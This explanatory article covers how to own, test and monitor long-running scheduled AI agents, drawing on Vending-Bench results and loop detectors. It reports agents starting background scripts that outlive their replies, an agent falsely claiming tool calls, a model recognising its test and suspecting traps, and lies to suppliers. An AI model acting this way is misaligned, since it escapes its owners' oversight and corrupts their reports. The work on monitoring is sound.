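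OpenAI warns that a completed task can use part of a plan's allowance even if it posts no update, because the model has still done the processing. A user who sees no messages may assume that nothing is running. OpenClaw's condition watchers avoid most of this usage because they don't call the model when nothing has changed. A watcher that runs every 30 seconds could make 2,880 checks a day without using any tokens.

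### An owner for each background job

People can renew or cancel a job only if they know it exists. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, a non-owner made the requests, the agents created the jobs, and someone else owned the server the jobs ran on. A useful record of each job would state who is responsible for it, who requested it, what it is for and when it should end.

Restricting who can create jobs helps only partly. OpenClaw reserves its /loop chat command for the agent's owner, but in the tests Ash started its scripts in response to the researcher's ordinary request in a chat channel. To prevent this, the harness would have to check who made the request before letting the agent start anything that continues after its reply.

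Products can also create jobs without a user's request. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may add a task called "Weekly finances update", and OpenAI's help page explains why users are receiving a report they never set up. They can pause or delete the task on the page that lists their scheduled tasks.

OpenClaw's *Automations* describes similar commands for listing jobs and seeing their past runs. Flux's polling job should appear in such a list because it was a cron job. Ash's two shell scripts would not, because the agent started them outside the scheduler. The owner would have to check the machine's running processes to find them, or have the harness record every background process an agent starts and stop it after a set time.

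## Testing and monitoring an agent that never finishes

A list of background jobs shows an owner what is running, but the owner has to test or monitor each job to find out whether it still works. Most tests of agents use tasks that end when the agent succeeds. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business, the work continues until the test ends. Andon Labs published it in February 2025, ten months before launching the radio stations.

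### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers through web searches and orders from them by email. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula based on price, weather and the day of the week determines what customers buy. The agent can't stock the machine or collect cash itself, so it delegates those jobs to a second agent with its own tools. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

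None of these jobs is hard, but the agent has to keep doing them for months. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which uses about 25 million tokens and takes five to ten hours of real time. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model's input includes only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, well above the $844 that one person made in a five-hour session. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model had runs that broke down.

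### From a late delivery to a loop

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent treated its first order as delivered before it had arrived. Backlund and Petersson saw this mistake in many runs. A confirmation email gives the expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent tells the second agent to fill the machine. If the goods arrive later that day, the second agent finds nothing to load and returns an error.

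The agent would have solved the problem by checking the inventory again later, but instead it looked for a support team that did not exist. It wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, and at message 245 it announced the closure by email. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the agent took the charges for theft and reported them to the FBI at message 359.

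Whenever an agent writes text without calling a tool, the harness sends it the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." At message 391, the agent replied that the business was dead and that any further message would get the same response. Its later replies repeated much the same thing in new forms, including a criminal database entry, a notice about the laws of physics and a bracketed description of silence. The last reply, at message 1,076, was empty. The agent still had $476 by its own count, which was enough to start again.

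Neither a duplicate filter nor a count of repeated tool calls would have caught most of these replies. The worst o3-mini run also began with a misread delivery, and the agent later stopped calling tools. For about 1,300 messages, it kept writing that it was advancing to the next day "using the wait_for_next_day tool" without calling it, so the day never changed.

Some agents recovered. One that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and wrote despairing replies for hundreds of messages. Shortly after message 1,000 it checked its inbox, and about 80 messages later it noticed the date on an email it had seen some time before. It worked out from this that the goods had arrived and began selling them.

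Without the daily fee for operating the machine, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for one day after another.

### Whether a full memory caused the breakdowns

The agent's memory is full once its history reaches 30,000 tokens, after which the oldest text drops out. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which this happened with the average day on which sales stopped:

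| Model | Memory full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | Day 57 | Day 71 |
| GPT-4o | Day 50 | Day 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Day 47 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Day 9 | Day 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, which the paper takes as evidence that growing input alone does not explain the breakdowns. But without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. Even this doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns, because a model that writes many messages per simulated day will tend both to fill its memory and to break down on earlier days.

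The gaps between the columns are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with larger memories when Backlund and Petersson compared limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, so lack of room was probably not its main problem. A misread delivery can start a breakdown at any time. The recent history then consists largely of the agent's own account of the crisis, which could sustain the breakdown through self-reinforcement, though the paper doesn't test this.

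### Current models over a simulated year

In the second version, each run covers a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders and tells them exactly how it will score them. These are some of the results that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists for agents that started with $500, from lowest to highest:

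| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Grok 4.3, which did worst, was running DJ Grok's station in May when listeners found it stuck on one sentence. The large gains since then show how quickly a result about one version can become outdated. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra made.

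It is unclear whether loops still occur. Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, whereas in the first version all the main models used far fewer tools after about 120 days. These models therefore seem unlikely to collapse for hundreds of messages. But steady tool use doesn't rule out a loop, because DJ Gemini kept searching the web while stuck in one. Andon doesn't publish a count of loops, and its September post is about lies to suppliers and similar misconduct.

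Five or six runs per model are also too few to rule out an occasional loop. If none of six runs contains a loop, the true share of runs that do could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a loop. At Andon Labs' stated cost per run, those would cost about $6,100 for GPT-6 Sol ($104 each) and $47,800 for GPT-6 Astra ($810 each).

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, Andon found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It came 12th, and it also missed out on wholesale prices because it placed only small orders. An agent that suspects tricks may check its inputs more carefully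 than it would in ordinary work.

### Why tests of finite tasks say little about loops

METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite last 16 hours or more. Even a good score on those five would be weak evidence of how well a model would do DJ Grok's job. A person can read out the temperature in a few seconds, so each report is a very short task, and the hard part is doing it properly for the 25,000th time.

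A finite task also ends when the agent succeeds, so the tester never sees what the agent would do with another hundred turns and nothing left to achieve. The copies of Claude drifted into repetition under those conditions, which a scheduled agent faces for much of the time it runs.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, designed a benchmark to measure reliability on longer tasks. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, a quarter of which would take a person two hours or more, and collected 23,392 runs. But they limited each run to 70 steps, whereas DJ Grok made 480 broadcasts a day. To save money, they also had the harness stop any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, which cut off the simplest loops soon after they began.

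Repeating a short task many times doesn't solve the problem, because each attempt starts with a clean history. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the failures were concentrated on certain tasks.

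Failures can also be concentrated in time. An agent that is right 99% of the time over two years might get one report in every hundred wrong, or it might get every report wrong for a week. The average score is the same in both cases, but the agent was stuck only in the second, so a test has to record when errors occur.

### A detector based on entropy

Khanal and colleagues also propose a way to detect breakdowns while an agent is running. They use entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its calls over different tools. Let p(i) be the share of the last w calls that used tool i. The entropy at step t is

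H(t) = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i),

summed over the tools. The detector reports a breakdown at the first step where

H(t) > θ and H(t) − H(t − w) > δ.

The entropy must therefore be high and must also have risen since the previous window. They used a window of w = 5 calls, a threshold θ of 1.711 bits and δ = 0. With only five calls, entropy can take just seven values:

| Last five calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
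|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 bits | No |
| One tool four times, another once | 0.72 | No |
| One tool three times, another twice | 0.97 | No |
| One tool three times, two others once each | 1.37 | No |
| Two tools twice each, a third once | 1.52 | No |
| One tool twice, three others once each | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

In practice, the detector only reports agents that use at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that repeats the same call forever has an entropy of 0, so the detector will never report it.

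On the longest tasks, the entropy test flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models in the study, but no more than 4% of runs by any other model. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that capable agents probably switch between tools more often. An agent that searches the web, opens a page, reads a file and writes an answer has used four tools in four calls, which raises the entropy. The paper describes a spiralling agent as one that calls the same tool repeatedly with small changes, but that would lower the entropy, because the formula counts only which tool the agent used.

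Checking the flagged runs by hand would show which explanation is right. Khanal and colleagues left that for later work, so the detector's accuracy is unknown. They recommend saving the agent's progress and restarting it with a fresh context when an alarm goes off, but they haven't tested this either.

The detector would also misclassify a healthy scheduled agent. Suppose an agent only checks a thermometer all night, so the entropy of its recent tool calls is 0. In the morning a storm warning arrives, and the agent opens the warning, searches for road closures, updates its notes and posts an announcement. The last five calls now use five different tools, so the entropy jumps to 2.32 and the detector reports a breakdown, even though the agent is responding usefully to the warning. The detector would have raised no alarm if the agent had ignored the warning and kept checking the thermometer.

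The rule against three identical calls in six steps has the opposite fault. An agent that alternates between reading the thermometer and announcing the temperature makes the same thermometer call three times within six steps, so the rule would stop it in its third round, even if the thermometer had returned three different values.

A different kind of entropy, calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its next action, does fall before a loop. It is lower when the model is more certain about what comes next. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that it declined gradually, beginning tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started repeating itself. Their warning system uses a statistical test to compare recent turns with turns from runs that did not loop.

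Intervening when the entropy fell reduced looping only moderately. Raising the temperature cut the loop rate of Klear-8B-SFT from 26.7% to 22.9%, and summarising the history cut it to 24.5%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, raising the temperature cut the rate from 13.7% to 8.2%, and summarising cut it to 9.6%.

For a scheduled agent, the comparison would have to use healthy runs of the same job. A model that has read the thermometer every hour for a week will assign a probability close to 1 to its next call, as it should. If entropy is already close to zero in healthy runs, a further fall may be too small to detect. The method also needs token probabilities, which some providers of closed models don't make available.

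### One day of weather reports, measured four ways

Suppose an agent announces the temperature every three minutes and says "56 degrees" in all 480 reports of a day. Meanwhile the temperature rises evenly from 50 to 64. In whole degrees there are 15 different readings, each of which lasts for 32 reports. The table compares this agent with one that always reports the current reading, and adds a day on which the temperature stays at 56:

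| Day and agent | Exact duplicates of an earlier report | Within one degree | Looping weather calls | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming day, stuck, has stopped checking | 99.8% | 20% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Warming day, stuck, checks every time | 99.8% | 20% | 465 | 0 bits |
| Warming day, working | 96.9% | 100% | 465 | 3.91 bits |
| Steady day, stuck, has stopped checking | 99.8% | 100% | 0 | 0 bits |
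| Steady day, working | 99.8% | 100% | 479 | 0 bits |

The share of duplicates is nearly useless here. Even the working agent has only 15 different things to report on the warming day, so 465 of its 480 reports repeat an earlier one. If each report included the time, there would be no duplicates.

Accuracy identifies the stuck agents on the warming day, because their reports are within one degree only while the reading is 55, 56 or 57, which is 96 reports out of 480. But the owner needs a separate record of the temperature to calculate accuracy, and on the steady day a stuck agent is also 100% accurate.

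The looping-action rule from *DeLoop* gives its best score to an agent that has stopped checking, because it makes no calls and so can't repeat one. The agent that checks but ignores the result gets the same count as the working agent. The rule doesn't suit this job because the agent has to keep reading the thermometer, even if it often shows the same value.

Mutual information measures how much one can learn about the reading from the report. Let p(r, m) be the share of reports in which the reading was r and the message was m, and let p(r) and p(m) be the shares of each on its own. Then

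I = Σ p(r, m) × log₂ [p(r, m) / (p(r) × p(m))].

The stuck agent has only one message, so p(m) = 1 and p(r, m) = p(r). Every logarithm is log₂ 1, and the total is 0. For the working agent on the warming day, each matching pair has a share of 1/15, while p(r) × p(m) is 1/225. The ratio is 15, so the result is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits.

Mutual information detects dependence that accuracy misses. If a faulty conversion added ten degrees to every report, none would be correct, but the mutual information would still be 3.91 bits, and the owner would know to look for an error in the conversion. The calculation has to use the temperature from each message, not the full text. If every message contains a different time of day, each text is unique and matches exactly one reading, so the formula gives 3.91 bits even if every message gives the temperature as 56 degrees.

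This score still has two problems. On the steady day, the reading carries no information, so the correct agent scores 0, just like the stuck one. An agent could also score high without reading the thermometer. Because days usually warm up in the afternoon, a model that knows the time could make up a plausible temperature for each hour, and on an average day its reports would follow the readings quite closely.

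### Changing the input

Both problems come from waiting for real weather conditions that can test the agent. Feeding the agent a false reading solves both, because the agent can't infer the changed value from the real weather or the time.

The test should run on a copy of the agent, with the same history, files and prompt, so that no false report goes on air. The harness gives the copy a false reading, such as 61 instead of the real 56, and records its next message. The false reading should be plausible, because an agent that received 95 degrees in January could reasonably suspect a broken sensor. An unusual value might also reveal to the agent that it is being tested, as the staged problems in Vending-Bench 2 did to Claude Fable 5.2.

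Passing one test is weak evidence that an agent is following the reading. An agent that made up a temperature from 15 plausible values would match a single test reading one time in 15, but would match three in a row only about once in 3,400 attempts. An agent that is partly stuck and follows the reading half the time would pass five tests in a row about 3% of the time.

If the report doesn't change, the record of tool calls shows why:

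| Did the copy fetch the test reading? | Report | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Follows the reading | None found |
| Yes | Still 56 | The agent ignores the result |
| No | Still 56 | The agent has stopped checking |
| No | Some other value | The agent is guessing or using another source |

The two faults need different repairs. If the agent has stopped checking, the harness can fetch the reading and put it in the prompt. That won't help an agent that already had the new reading and wrote 56 anyway. Its history is the first thing to suspect, and the owner can check by repeating the test with a fresh context. An agent may have both faults, so if it has stopped checking, the owner should test it again with the reading already in its prompt.

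What the test covers also depends on where the tester inserts the false value. Changing the tool's result tests only the agent, while changing the sensor reading also tests the software in between, including any tool or duplicate blocker that keeps returning an old reading. If the agent's report reflects a change to the tool's result but not one at the sensor, the agent is working and the fault is in the software between them.

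Testers can use the same method for commentary, which has no correct answer to compare. They could give one copy of a radio agent a headline about a flood and another copy a headline about an election, then ask someone who sees only the two scripts to match them to the headlines. Guessing would succeed half the time. DJ Gemini used the same jargon for everything, so it would probably have done badly on this test.

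### A design for the weather report

A station that only needs accurate temperatures can leave the checking to ordinary code, as with OpenClaw's condition watchers. Every three minutes, the code saves the reading and the time it was taken. It calls the model only if the reading differs by at least a degree from the last one announced. On the warming day, the code makes 15 calls instead of 480.

The model receives the new reading and the last announced one, but nothing else from earlier broadcasts. It writes a sentence with a placeholder for the temperature, and the code inserts the number. The code must reject any sentence that contains its own temperature or lacks the placeholder, so that the model can't report an old temperature. Between changes, the station repeats the current sentence on the hour.

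If the sensor stops sending data, the code will find no change, and the station will keep announcing the last value. So if the newest measurement is more than 15 minutes old, the station should leave out the temperature and alert its owner.

Once a day, the harness runs a changed-input test on a copy of the whole system, starting at the sensor. Code now inserts the number, so this mainly tests the software, but it would also show if a later update had broken the connection. These tests should run on a separate scheduler from the agent's. If one scheduler ran both and failed, the reports and the tests would stop together, and nobody would get an alarm.

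A person should also review the output regularly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes how the company monitored seven real vending machines run by agents. Staff read most customer conversations, but the agents produced too much other text to check by hand, so other models read it in short, overlapping sections as it appeared. These models often couldn't tell whether an agent's statement was true because the section didn't contain the evidence. Andon occasionally gave much longer sections to a reasoning model. It also required a person to approve high-stakes actions, and a reviewer stopped one agent from emailing MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have a million dollars.

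The agents on that project also produced repetitive text. When Andon's staff had not dealt with some refunds for about half an hour, an agent acting as chief executive filled its reasoning with capitalized text about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". It wrote many similar passages and created nearly meaningless notes and tasks, a pattern that anyone reading a few lines would have noticed.

DJ Grok's weather line is harder to recognise, because "fifty six degrees with clear skies" is an ordinary sentence. A reviewer needs to see each report next to the weather reading from the same moment, and the sample should come from different hours and days. Twenty consecutive broadcasts at three-minute intervals cover only an hour, and the temperature might not change in that time. They also wouldn't reveal a daily cycle like DJ Gemini's eight show names.

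### What the design costs

Calling the model only on change introduces errors that constant reporting doesn't have. If the code compared each reading with the previous one instead of the last one announced, it could miss the whole day's warming. Readings from a sensor that measures in hundredths of a degree would rise by about 0.03 degrees every three minutes. No single increase would reach one degree, so the station would still be announcing 50 when the temperature was 64. Comparing with the last announced value keeps the error below one degree, except during the few minutes between measurements.

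Small fluctuations cause false alarms. If the sensor alternates between 56.4 and 56.6 and the code rounds before comparing, the rounded reading alternates between 56 and 57, and the code could call the model 480 times in a day. Comparing unrounded values avoids this. A two-degree threshold would filter out larger fluctuations and reduce the warming day's calls from 15 to 8, but the report would be a degree too low for nearly half the day.

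The code also detects only what someone has programmed it to check. A script that reads a thermometer will miss a flood warning that a model might find in an hourly web search. One open-ended model call a day, with a fresh context, would restore some of this coverage with little compute, though a warning could be up to a day old by the time the agent found it.

Testing also produces false alarms. If a working agent misstates the reading in 1% of tests, a daily test will raise three or four false alarms a year. Repeating a failed test immediately would reduce this to about one in 27 years, provided the two errors are independent, and would still catch a stuck agent because it would fail both tests.

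How often to test depends on how many wrong reports the owner can accept. If an agent gets stuck at a random moment, a daily test will find the problem after an average of 12 hours, or 240 reports, while an hourly test will find it after an average of 10 reports. For an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens, at the $0.41 per call worked out earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, daily tests cost $150 a year and hourly tests about $3,600. With an input of 5,000 tokens, each call costs about $0.03, so hourly tests cost roughly $260 a year.

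Human review takes time, and small samples miss intermittent faults. If 5% of reports are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten has a 60% chance of seeing no error, and would need to check about 60 to bring that chance below 5%. A loop that affects every broadcast is much easier to find. One report that doesn't match its weather reading would be enough to start an investigation, so even checking a few reports a week would probably have caught DJ Grok's weather line within its first week or two.
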